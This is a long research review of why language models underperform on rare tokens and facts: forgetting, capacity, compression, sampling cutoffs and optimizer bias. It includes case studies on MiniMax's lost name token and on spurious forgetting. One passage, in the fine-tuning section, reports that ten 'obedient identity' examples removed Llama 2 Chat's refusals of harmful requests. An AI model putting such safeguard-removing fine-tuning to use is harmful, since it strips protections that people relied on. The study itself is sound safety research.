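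If the developers also released the state of the training algorithm and the order of the data, the researcher can use the injection method, which takes far less computation than training from the start. *SwaFlow* (2026), a set of experimental models that generate text from random noise, comes with 386 such states and code to reconstruct the data used at any step. Continuing training for a few thousand steps is enough to measure short gaps, but not gaps of 100,000 steps.

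None of this works for closed models such as GPT-5, because outsiders can't see their checkpoints or training data.

### What each result means

The table assumes that the researcher has matched the number of exposures and included both sets of controls.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model never did better on the item than on similar untrained items, even just after an exposure | The model did not learn the item, so it could not forget it |
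| Each exposure produces a similar gain at every gap length, but less of it is left after longer gaps | Forgetting between exposures explains at least part of the weakness |
| Gains are smaller when gaps are longer, but the model keeps the same share of them | Weaker learning explains the difference, perhaps because the examples were packed together |
| Scores are about the same at every gap length | Gaps of that length do little harm, and the number of exposures or another cause explains why rare items do worse |
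| Rare and frequent items drop by similar amounts | The cause affects the whole model, so gaps are an unlikely explanation |
| Untrained items drop as much as the item does | The model's general predictions changed, and there is no sign that it lost what the exposures taught |
| The item drops after its exposures stop for good | The model forgot it, but the gaps between earlier exposures need not be the reason |
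| The model fails on the item but relearns it faster than a comparable new one | The model kept part of what it learned |
| Only the finished model is available, and it does worse on rare items | The result fits forgetting and several other causes equally well |

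## Other causes that also hurt rare items most

At least six causes besides forgetting can make a trained model do badly on rare items, and several can affect one model at once.

### Too few exposures

A model may never have seen a rare item often enough to learn it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, measured how closely recall follows frequency in OLMo-7B. They asked the model for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages at many checkpoints. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The chance of correct recall rose with the logarithm of that count. The correlation was weak after 10,000 steps, 0.95 after 30,000 and 0.93 after 400,000.

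Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones in each language. In English it was 108, and a rule based on that number was right for 82% of facts. Always predicting success would have been right for about 80%, the share of English facts the model recalled. In Catalan the best count was 2,506, but the model also recalled 384 facts below it. They traced most such cases to the same fact being common in English, so a count in one language can understate how much a model has seen of a fact.

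The correlation fits forgetting just as well, since frequent facts also have shorter gaps between exposures. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and barely improved over the next 350,000 steps, although the model had seen roughly eight times as much text by step 400,000. If the number of exposures alone decided recall, the model should have kept learning rarer facts. Forgetting or limited capacity would explain the plateau more easily, unless the remaining questions were hard for some other reason.

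Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 invented people, and controlled how many times each person appeared, from 1 to 256. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures. But Lu and Zhang spread the exposures evenly over some 30,500 steps, so the gap between exposures shrank as the count rose, from about 3,800 steps for a person who appeared eight times to about 120 for one who appeared 256 times.

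Checkpoints can distinguish forgetting from too few exposures. If an item has simply had too few exposures, the probability the model assigns to it should rise at each exposure and hold steady in between, so later checkpoints should do better than earlier ones. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn low-frequency tokens substantially later in training than frequent ones, as slow learning would produce.

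### Limited capacity

A network has limited capacity, and training fills it with whatever lowers the average loss most. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, so a billion-parameter model that stored nothing else could hold at most about 235 million birthdays.

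A model's size limits how much it can memorize. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a tiny model with 1,930 parameters recalled 8.2% of a list of capital cities, while one with 6,220 parameters recalled all of them. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total amount a model memorizes levels off near its capacity. At that point, if the training set becomes ten times larger, the model memorizes about a tenth as much of each example.

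Dividing memory equally would hurt frequent and rare facts alike. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) analyzes this case, in which *B* bits shared by *M* facts leave *B*/*M* bits for each, and fidelity can drop as *M* grows even without overwriting. But a model can divide its memory unequally. Suppose it has room for 1,000 facts and the data contain 800 frequent facts and 800 rare ones. It minimizes average loss by storing all the frequent facts and 200 of the rare ones, which gives 100% accuracy on the frequent facts and 25% on the rare ones. Huang and colleagues' ranking of features by utility generalizes this calculation.

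A larger model should do better on rare items whether the problem is limited capacity or forgetting, so comparing model sizes doesn't show which is the cause. A test that compares items seen equally often but at different gaps can tell them apart, because shorter gaps shouldn't help if the only problem is capacity.

### Facts that the data cannot teach

Some errors would occur even in a model that had unlimited capacity and never forgot anything. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A person's name or job does not reveal their birthday, so a model that has not read the date can only guess.

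Their argument starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose ten statements about birthdays include four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three obscure people. Three of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, so the method estimates that about 30% of further statements would be about people not in the sample. A model that imitates the source of these statements will also produce birthdays for people it has never read about, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

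Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training statements, and *s* is the share of them about people who appear exactly once. *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the data. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, because simply rescaling the probabilities would correct a mismatch and lower the loss.

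If *s* is 20%, δ is zero and *N* is 100 million statements, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. This minimum falls to about 8% with a million statements. With 10,000, the correction terms exceed *s*, so the formula gives no minimum. The limit therefore matters for very large collections of facts.

The formula uses the facts seen once in training to estimate how many others the model never saw. It doesn't imply that the model must make errors on the facts it saw once. A model could remember every birthday in its training data and still make errors at this rate on questions drawn from the same source, and none of those errors would be caused by forgetting.

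The result also applies only to a model that has been pretrained and not trained further. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which avoids the error but means the model no longer imitates the original text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. If a model gets wrong a fact that its training data mention fifty times, the error must have another cause.

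### Compression after training

Developers often shrink a finished model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning removes some of the weights, and quantization stores them with fewer bits. Neither trains the model on anything new, so the damage they cause isn't forgetting, though a user who talks only to the compressed model might mistake it for forgetting.

Researchers already knew that heavy pruning barely changed the overall accuracy of image networks. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that the damage fell mostly on the less frequent kinds of image, which people also found harder to classify. High levels of pruning made the damage much more uneven than quantization did.

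Pruning may hurt rare items most partly because of how it chooses which weights to remove. Many methods run the model on a small sample of text, perhaps 128 passages, and keep the weights that matter for it. Such a sample will miss most rare words, so the weights those words depend on appear unimportant. *Frequency Matters* (2026) found that a sample chosen for a wider vocabulary protected different weights and improved results on rare material, but somewhat worsened them on common material. The sample's overall variety predicted how well the model withstood pruning, with a correlation of 0.94, but the number of rare tokens in it did not.

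Newer results on language models don't fit the image result well. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the compressed models were still most accurate on popular entities, but they usually lost a larger share of their original accuracy on those than on obscure ones. In one case of mild pruning, a model lost about 19% of its previously correct answers about obscure entities and 38–40% of those about more popular ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

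The obscure facts that a model answers correctly before compression are a select group. Some may be unusually well stored, and others may be lucky guesses from general patterns that compression would leave intact, such as inferring a person's nationality from their name. Wu and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but their result means that a claim such as "compression hurts rare facts most" needs to state whether it refers to final accuracy or to the share of correct answers lost.

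Low precision *during* training can instead slow the learning of facts. Lu and Zhang trained models in a simulated 4-bit format, and these needed 1.5 times as many exposures as models trained at higher precision to reach the same recall of facts in web text, although the average loss on unseen text differed by only 2%. Part of the gap came from running the 4-bit model in 4-bit form at test time, but the 4-bit model still needed 1.3 times as many exposures when both models ran at the higher precision.

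For compression after training, the test is simple for anyone who has the original weights: run them on the same questions.

### Training on text that models wrote

Rare items can also disappear from the training data before a new model is trained. If developers train the model partly on text that an earlier model generated, that text may not contain the rare items because it is a finite sample.

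Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that a word with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* generated tokens:

(1 − *p*)^*M*

A word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100,000. For a word five times as common, the chance is 0.7%. If each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, the losses accumulate, because a word that drops out cannot return. The rarer word has about a 53% chance of being gone after two generations and 63% after three.

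In this calculation the word's *average* frequency doesn't change, and in the runs where it survives, it tends to become more common. Riis's model therefore has no built-in preference against rare words and loses them only by chance. It is a simple model based on counts of short word sequences, and it gives an unseen word a probability of exactly zero. A neural network gives every token some probability, so it can still produce a word missing from its training data, though very rarely.

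Actual generated text may lean further toward common material. *Future of AI Models* (2025) describes synthetic samples as containing too many likely values and too few unlikely ones. This would make rare items less frequent on average, in addition to any random losses.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Position* points out that the most dramatic collapses often come from experiments that replace all the real data in every round, which developers have no reason to do. The subtler loss of diversity remains a concern, especially for languages with little real text, where generated text can easily outweigh it.

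Counting the items in each category can also miss the damage. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mix of real pictures of clothing and pictures made by the previous version. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, and pictures near the edge of the category had taken their place.

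When an item becomes rarer in the training data or disappears from it, a new version of a model can look as if it has forgotten what the old version could do. Comparing the two versions' training data reveals the cause.

### Cutoffs when the model writes

A model can retain a rare word, give it a sensible probability and still never write it. A separate rule uses the model's probabilities to pick each token, and many such rules discard unlikely tokens before picking. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

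In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". With *p* set to 0.95, "is" alone exceeds that threshold, so the model can never write "My name was", even though that is good English.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often these rules exclude words that people use. They checked whether five open models could have produced each token of 5,261 human-written passages from fiction, news and Wikipedia under a given rule.

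| Rule | Human-chosen tokens the model could not have written |
|---|---|
| Top-*k*, *k* = 10 | 18% |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 50 | 8% |
| Top-*p*, *p* = 0.9 | 8% |
| Top-*p*, *p* = 0.95 | 4% |

In a separate test on GPT-2 models with *k* = 10, the rule excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". The researchers did not control for how common each word was, so this is only indirect evidence that the cutoffs exclude rare words. The inference is reasonable because a word that is rare in the training data usually gets a low probability.

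A rule that drops only tokens below a fixed probability excluded 4.2% of human-chosen tokens at its most permissive setting, compared with 8.8% for top-*p* at 0.9 in the same analysis. The weights were identical in both cases, so forgetting can't account for the difference.

Some newer models lose rare words without any cutoff of this kind. *GRAFT* (2026) examined a family of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of choosing one word after another. Their text used common words about as human writing does but contained too few rare ones. Too little training was an unlikely cause, since one of the models had trained on five times as many tokens as a GPT-2 model of comparable size. The problem was largely absent in translation, because the models could copy rare words from the source. *GRAFT* attributes the shortage to the lack of a step that samples individual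 words.

Sampling cutoffs also make training on generated text more harmful to rare words. In Riis's calculation, a rare word keeps its average frequency across generations. But if the first model generates text with a top-*k* rule, words outside the cutoff never reach the second model's training data, and their average frequency falls in every round.

### A bias that grows with the gap

None of these six causes makes performance depend on the time since the last exposure once frequency is equal. The optimizer can create this dependence even when items don't compete for the same weights. Adam's scaling of updates, which gradually weakens tokens that are absent from fine-tuning data, also affects rare tokens. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, showed that the scaling shrinks the large upward step when a rare token appears and enlarges the small downward steps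 during the gap that follows. The token therefore settles at a probability below its real frequency.

Kar derived the bias for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, when a token appears at regular intervals. With a common setting that averages gradients over about 20 steps, a token that appears every 20 steps ends up with 77% of its true frequency, and one that appears every 100 steps ends up with 22%. Irregular gaps made the bias worse in simulations. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale updates, had almost no bias.

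Smaller batches lengthen the gaps, which worsens the bias. With 4,096 tokens per step, the bias would affect tokens rarer than about one in 80,000, which includes many ordinary words. With the roughly 4 million tokens per step used to train OLMo, it would affect only tokens rarer than one in 80 million. Small-scale experiments on forgetting are therefore much more likely to be affected than large pretraining runs. A researcher can check for the bias by repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent, although changing the optimizer will have other effects too.

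### What each cause predicts

The table lists each cause as if it acted alone. Savings do not by themselves show that a model forgot an item, because a model that has partly learned the item also has a head start on it, even if it never knew the item better.

| Cause | Error by frequency | Time since last exposure, at equal frequency | Earlier checkpoints | Speed of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
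| Forgetting between exposures | Higher for rare items | Error grows with time | Better soon after an exposure | Often faster than for a new item |
| Too few exposures | Higher for rare items | No effect | No better, and usually worse | Faster than for a new item if the model had partly learned it |
| Limited capacity | Higher for rare and complex items | No effect | No better | Like a new item, and learning it may displace something else |
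| Facts that the data cannot teach | Highest for facts that never appear | Does not apply to facts that never appeared | No better | Like a new item |
| Compression after training | Higher for rare items, but frequent ones may lose a larger share | No effect | The uncompressed weights do better | Probably fast, if the weights still hold most of the item |
| Training on generated text | Higher for items that were rare in the original data | No effect | No better in the same run, though an older model may do better | Like a new item if it vanished from the data |
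| Cutoffs when generating | Rare words missing from the output | No effect, unless the word's probability changes | Same omissions under the same rule | No relearning needed, because changing the rule restores the words |
| Optimizer bias | Rare tokens get too little probability | Probability falls during the gap | Better soon after an exposure | Not established |

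## Three language-model failures put to the test

Testing for forgetting requires an earlier checkpoint, which researchers had for three well-documented failures. One model could not write a singer's name, another got worse at certain tasks during pretraining, and several lost abilities during fine-tuning but soon regained them. Later training caused all three failures, but the evidence doesn't show that long gaps between exposures caused any of them.

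### A name the model could not write

Ma Jiaqi leads the Chinese boy band Teens in Times. Users of the M2 language models noticed that the models could name his group and the date of his debut but could not write his name. The Chinese company that develops them, MiniMax, published its investigation in 2026 as *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?*

One of the 200,064 tokens in the models' vocabulary is the whole given name "Jiaqi". MiniMax first suspected that the model had never learned this token. Pretraining might have split the name into its two Chinese characters, leaving the combined token almost untrained and so improbable that the sampling cutoff always discarded it.

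The evidence ruled this out. Every token has an input vector, which represents the token when the model reads it, and an output vector, which sets how strongly the model predicts it. The input vector for "Jiaqi" had a normal length, and its nearest neighbours were the names of other Chinese celebrities. When MiniMax gave the pretrained model two example questions about members of other bands and then asked who led Teens in Times, the model wrote "Ma Jiaqi". After fine-tuning, the model avoided the name given the same prompt.

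The model therefore had the ability at an earlier checkpoint but lacked it at a later one. A sampling cutoff can't explain the difference, because the fine-tuned model still failed when MiniMax had it always pick the most probable token.

The fine-tuning data contained fewer than five samples with the name. Fine-tuning barely changed the name's input vector but changed its output vector more than almost any other in the vocabulary. The output vector's neighbours had mostly been personal names, but after fine-tuning they included markers for calling software tools and meaningless strings such as "EFCFFF".

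### Why only the output vector moved

At each position in a text, the model computes a list of numbers *h* that summarizes what it has read so far. The score for token *i* is the dot product of *h* and the token's output vector *w*ᵢ. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*h* · *w*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h* · *w*ⱼ)

The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent therefore changes the output vectors as follows:

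- the token that came next: *w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + η(1 − *p*ᵢ)*h*
- every other token: *w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ − η*p*ᵢ*h*

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the token that came next, 0.299 to another token and 0.001 to "Jiaqi". Training moves their output vectors by 0.3, −0.299 and −0.001 times η*h*, respectively. It therefore slightly lowers the score of "Jiaqi" at every position where another token comes next, even if the text has nothing to do with the singer.

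During pretraining, the name's occasional appearances offset these pushes. The two roughly balance when the model's average probability for a token matches the token's real frequency. If a model gives the name an average probability of one in a million, and that probability stays the same, the downward pushes add up to about 100 over 100 million fine-tuning predictions. Each appearance contributes at most 1 in the other direction, so five appearances offset at most 5 of that 100.

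The model uses the token's input vector only when the token appears in the text. When the token is absent, the vector doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and only weight decay changes it. This explains why the model could still read the name and connect it with the right facts.

Some models, including the one that *Stop Jostling* (2026) analyses, use the same vector for input and output. In such a model, the downward pushes should also affect how the model processes an absent word as input. *Stop Jostling* calls these pushes "marginalization" and reports that they can be significant for rare tokens and for languages with little training data.

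Most of the harm seems to come from ordinary text. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) separated the pushes on a rare token's output vector by whether the next token in the text was common or rare. The model's perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with the pushes from common tokens as without them. The pushes from other rare tokens didn't cause similar damage.

Han and colleagues, who traced forgetting to tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, also measured which way the output vectors moved. They looked at 85,143 absent tokens in a Qwen model retrained on Korean and 1,242 in a Pythia model retrained on mathematics. In each model, the vectors for absent tokens moved mostly in one shared direction. Tokens that did appear were pushed the same way, but their own training signal diluted the effect.

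Kar points out that lowering every token's score by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged. The damage comes from lowering the scores of absent tokens relative to the rest. The shared direction of this push may also explain why the singer's name ended up close to meaningless strings, which were probably just as rare in the fine-tuning data.

### Twenty exposures for every token

To test its explanation, MiniMax fine-tuned the model on extra data. It divided the vocabulary into lists of about 8,000 tokens, shuffled them, and built about 500 conversations in which the user asks the model to repeat a list and the model does so. Covering the whole vocabulary takes 25 lists, so each token appears about 20 times in the model's replies.

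The extra data kept the output vectors close to their pretrained versions, with cosine similarity never below 0.97. With the standard data, the similarity fell below 0.95 for 4.9% of tokens and as low as 0.33 for one token.

The model that received the extra data passed 13 of 16 checks, including the singer's name, while the model fine-tuned on standard data passed 4. The standard model's mistakes were often near misses. In one check it wrote the Japanese word *chanto* instead of *kichinto*, though both mean roughly "properly". In another, MiniMax asked it to repeat a Chinese word for local taxes three times, and it repeated a different word.

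These scores exaggerate how much an ordinary user would notice. MiniMax picked many of the checks because the standard model was already known to fail them, or because they tested the tokens whose output vectors had changed the most.

MiniMax also counted how often the models slipped into the wrong language, using 100 answers to each prompt:

| Prompt | Wrong language | Standard data | With extra data |
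|---|---|---|---|
| Korean request for a short story | Chinese | 49%, or 30% elsewhere in the post | 38% |
| Japanese question about New Year's gift money | Russian | 47% | 1% |
| Japanese question about a shrine on Mount Fuji | Russian | 5% | 1% |

The large improvement in Japanese fits the explanation. With standard data, 29.7% of Japanese tokens had a similarity below 0.95, compared with 3–5% in each of the other language groups.

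The Korean result is weak, and MiniMax reports it inconsistently. The extra data improved the standard model's rate by 11 points if that rate was 49%, but worsened it by 8 points if it was 30%. With only 100 answers from each model, chance could easily produce either difference. In Korean, 3.3% of tokens had drifted that far, so there was little drift for the extra data to prevent. MiniMax suspects that the training data contained samples that mixed Chinese and Korean.

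The singer's name is a clear but narrow case of forgetting. The model could write the name after pretraining but lost that ability during fine-tuning, unless the fine-tuning data included the name often enough. It kept its other knowledge of the singer throughout.

The experiment can't show whether long gaps caused the failure, because the extra data raised the number of exposures from fewer than five to at least 20 and also shortened the gaps between them. A matched-frequency test would give every token 20 exposures in each of two runs, packed together in one run and spread over all of fine-tuning in the other.

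It is also unclear whether the name's rarity in pretraining mattered. More than 40% of the tokens whose output vectors changed most were everyday Japanese expressions that were fairly common in the blogs used for pretraining but nearly absent from the fine-tuning conversations. This fits Han and colleagues' account, in which a token's absence from the new data matters more than its rarity in the old data.

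### Getting worse during pretraining

A model can also get worse at a task during pretraining, while still training on the same shuffled mixture. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested the eight Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens into training.

The study used 12 multiple-choice tasks on which larger models were known to do worse than smaller ones. Ten came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. The other two were versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions. The largest Pythia model got worse on eight of the 12 tasks during training. The evidence was clear for five of those eight, where larger models also declined faster.

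One of the five, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and then gives the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model must choose between "heavy" and "fonder". As training went on, the models increasingly chose "fonder".

The gap argument predicts that rare patterns become too weak, so it gives no reason to expect this failure. The correct answer is a common word that the model sees constantly in training and has just seen in the prompt. The model probably came to predict the familiar saying, a frequent pattern, too strongly. Suppose the instruction always adds 2 to the score for "heavy", while the saying adds 1 to the score for "fonder" early in training and 4 later. With these invented numbers, the probability of "heavy" falls from 73% to 12%, even though the instruction's effect on its score hasn't changed.

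The earlier, higher score is also poor evidence that the model once had the ability. A model that hasn't yet learned the saying has little tendency to choose "fonder", so it may pick "heavy" just because the word is in the prompt. MiniMax's pretrained model, by contrast, could only have produced the singer's name if it had learned the name.

In *Inverse Scaling*, the contest's organizers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), similarly suggest that larger models do worse on Memo Trap because they rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt when the two conflict. Most of the model families they tested got steadily worse at the task with scale, and GPT-4 scored below chance. They also note that the task is flawed because a model that chooses "fonder" might be planning a longer sentence that ends in "heavy".

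The proposed explanations for other tasks that got worse are different. In Hindsight Neglect, the examples in the prompt suggest a misleading rule for judging whether a bet was wise. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must break a repeating pattern that it would normally continue. TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, which are common in the text that models learn to imitate. In each explanation, the wrong answer continues a pattern that the training data or the prompt strongly supports.

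*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured memorization directly. Nine models tried to complete riddles word for word, and they also answered the original riddles and altered versions for which the memorized answer was wrong. For each standard-deviation increase in how well a model could recite a riddle, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original and fell by 24% on the altered version. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if strong memories override what the prompt asks.

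Michaelov and Bergen did not test why the Pythia models declined. The checkpoints are public, so other researchers could track the probability of "fonder" after the opening of the saying, with no instruction. They could also track the probability of the requested last word when the same instruction comes with an unfamiliar sentence. If the first probability rises during training and the second holds steady, the model has learned the saying too strongly. If the second falls, the model is getting worse at following the instruction, and forgetting is a possible explanation again.

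### What later models do on such tasks

Some of these declines reverse in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 prize-winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, fell throughout on four, and improved steadily on one.

One proposed explanation is that each task contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can ignore it and do the real one. Memo Trap was among the six tasks on which performance recovered, but the largest model still did no better, or only slightly better, than the smallest. Adding one worked example with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised the scores of PaLM models with 8 billion or more parameters.

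Changing the prompt doesn't alter the weights, so if it improves the score, the model already had what it needed to answer correctly. This helps diagnose the failure. More reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude models became less accurate on simple counting questions with several distracting details as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfect.

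In newer open models, performance on such tasks repeatedly rises and falls during pretraining. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed OLMo 3 and Apertus through their published checkpoints. In one test, they gave a model a series of arithmetic problems whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asked for 68 − 60. A model that copies the pattern gives the next number in the series, while one that does the arithmetic answers 8.

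OLMo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary tests stayed stable throughout pretraining. The swings also appeared when Wen and colleagues measured probabilities instead of counting right answers. One extra training step hardly changed the results, so the swings must build up over many steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

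Wen and colleagues think that the ability to do the real task competes for limited capacity with simpler habits the model learned early, and that recent training data determine which one dominates. In a small, preliminary experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on three selections of the original data. Randomly chosen data produced the usual swings. Data that had encouraged pattern-copying in the original run kept the model copying, and data that had encouraged real arithmetic kept it doing arithmetic.

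This suggests that recent exposures affect whether an ability shows, but it doesn't test the gap argument because the researchers changed which text the model saw without varying the gaps between exposures to the same text.

The swings also make a single drop between two checkpoints hard to interpret. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that models' answers to individual questions kept flipping between right and wrong, even late in training. Michaelov and Bergen had only eight checkpoints for each model. Chance swings probably don't explain the decline on Memo Trap, which was consistent across models, but they could explain the declines on the three tasks where only the largest one or two Pythia models got worse.

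### Abilities that come back after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model fail at something that its weights still support. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of invented people. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and employers, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

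Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps. At each checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model for one pass through the questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. Copies made during those first 150 steps scored almost 100%, and the copy made at the end of training on the new people scored 96%.

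The retraining questions contained no answers to the test questions, and nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's. Retraining could restore the model's general ability to answer this kind of question, but the answers themselves must have survived in the weights. This is much stronger evidence of retention than ordinary savings.

Recovering an ability by changing the prompt is even better evidence, because it involves no retraining. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues (2024) in which language models recovered lost abilities this way.

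Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals written by the original model, brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because ten refusals might be enough to teach a model to refuse even if it had never done so before.

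Zheng and colleagues describe performance as a combination of knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. In the biography experiment, the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier fine-tuning on questions about the original people. The researchers concluded that these steps undid what that fine-tuning had taught the model about using its knowledge. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers closest to the input.

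Palit and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism. In their experiments, fine-tuning first shifted the model's answers to all questions toward the new answers, including questions about people it had already learned about. Once the model had learned the new facts, normalization, a step that rescales activations inside the network, removed the shift, and the old answers returned.

Zheng and colleagues compared several ways to protect the answers about the original people. All the models in this table learned the new people almost perfectly:

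| Method | Accuracy on the original people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13% |
| Rehearsal with questions the model generated | 19% |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early | 44% |
| Rehearsal with 20% of the old questions | 77% |
| Rehearsal with 50% of the old questions | 81% |

Rehearsal with generated questions did poorly because fewer than a fifth of the questions were valid and distinct and matched a real question from the old data. Elastic weight consolidation failed because its estimates of which weights mattered did not pick out those in the lowest layers.

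Freezing layers works best when the new training requires little new knowledge. After training on the ten obedient-identity examples with its lowest six layers frozen, the model complied with about 1% of harmful requests, compared with nearly 100% without freezing. But on a task that required learning new facts, freezing six layers reduced the success rate from 62% to 51%.

Hidden abilities can become unrecoverable as fine-tuning continues. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on a version with some of the rules removed. The networks quickly stopped using the removed rules. For a while, retraining on the full grammar restored most of those rules much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. Longer fine-tuning increased the retraining needed, until the networks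 had no advantage over one with random weights. A successful recovery therefore shows only that the knowledge survived up to that checkpoint.

How long an ability survives may depend on how well the model learned it before fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that mixing some of the later training examples into pretraining made them harder to forget. When OLMo 2 7B was further fine-tuned on chemistry text, its performance also fell less on examples it had predicted well before any fine-tuning. This may be partly because performance on those examples had improved less in the first round of fine-tuning, so there was less to lose.

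None of this supports the gap argument in Zheng and colleagues' case. Questions about all the original people stopped at the same moment, so a difference in gaps can't explain why the model failed on nearly all of them within 150 steps. The 96% recovery also shows that most of the failure was not a loss of stored facts. Real forgetting could account for at most about four percentage points by the end of training, though longer fine-tuning might have increased it.
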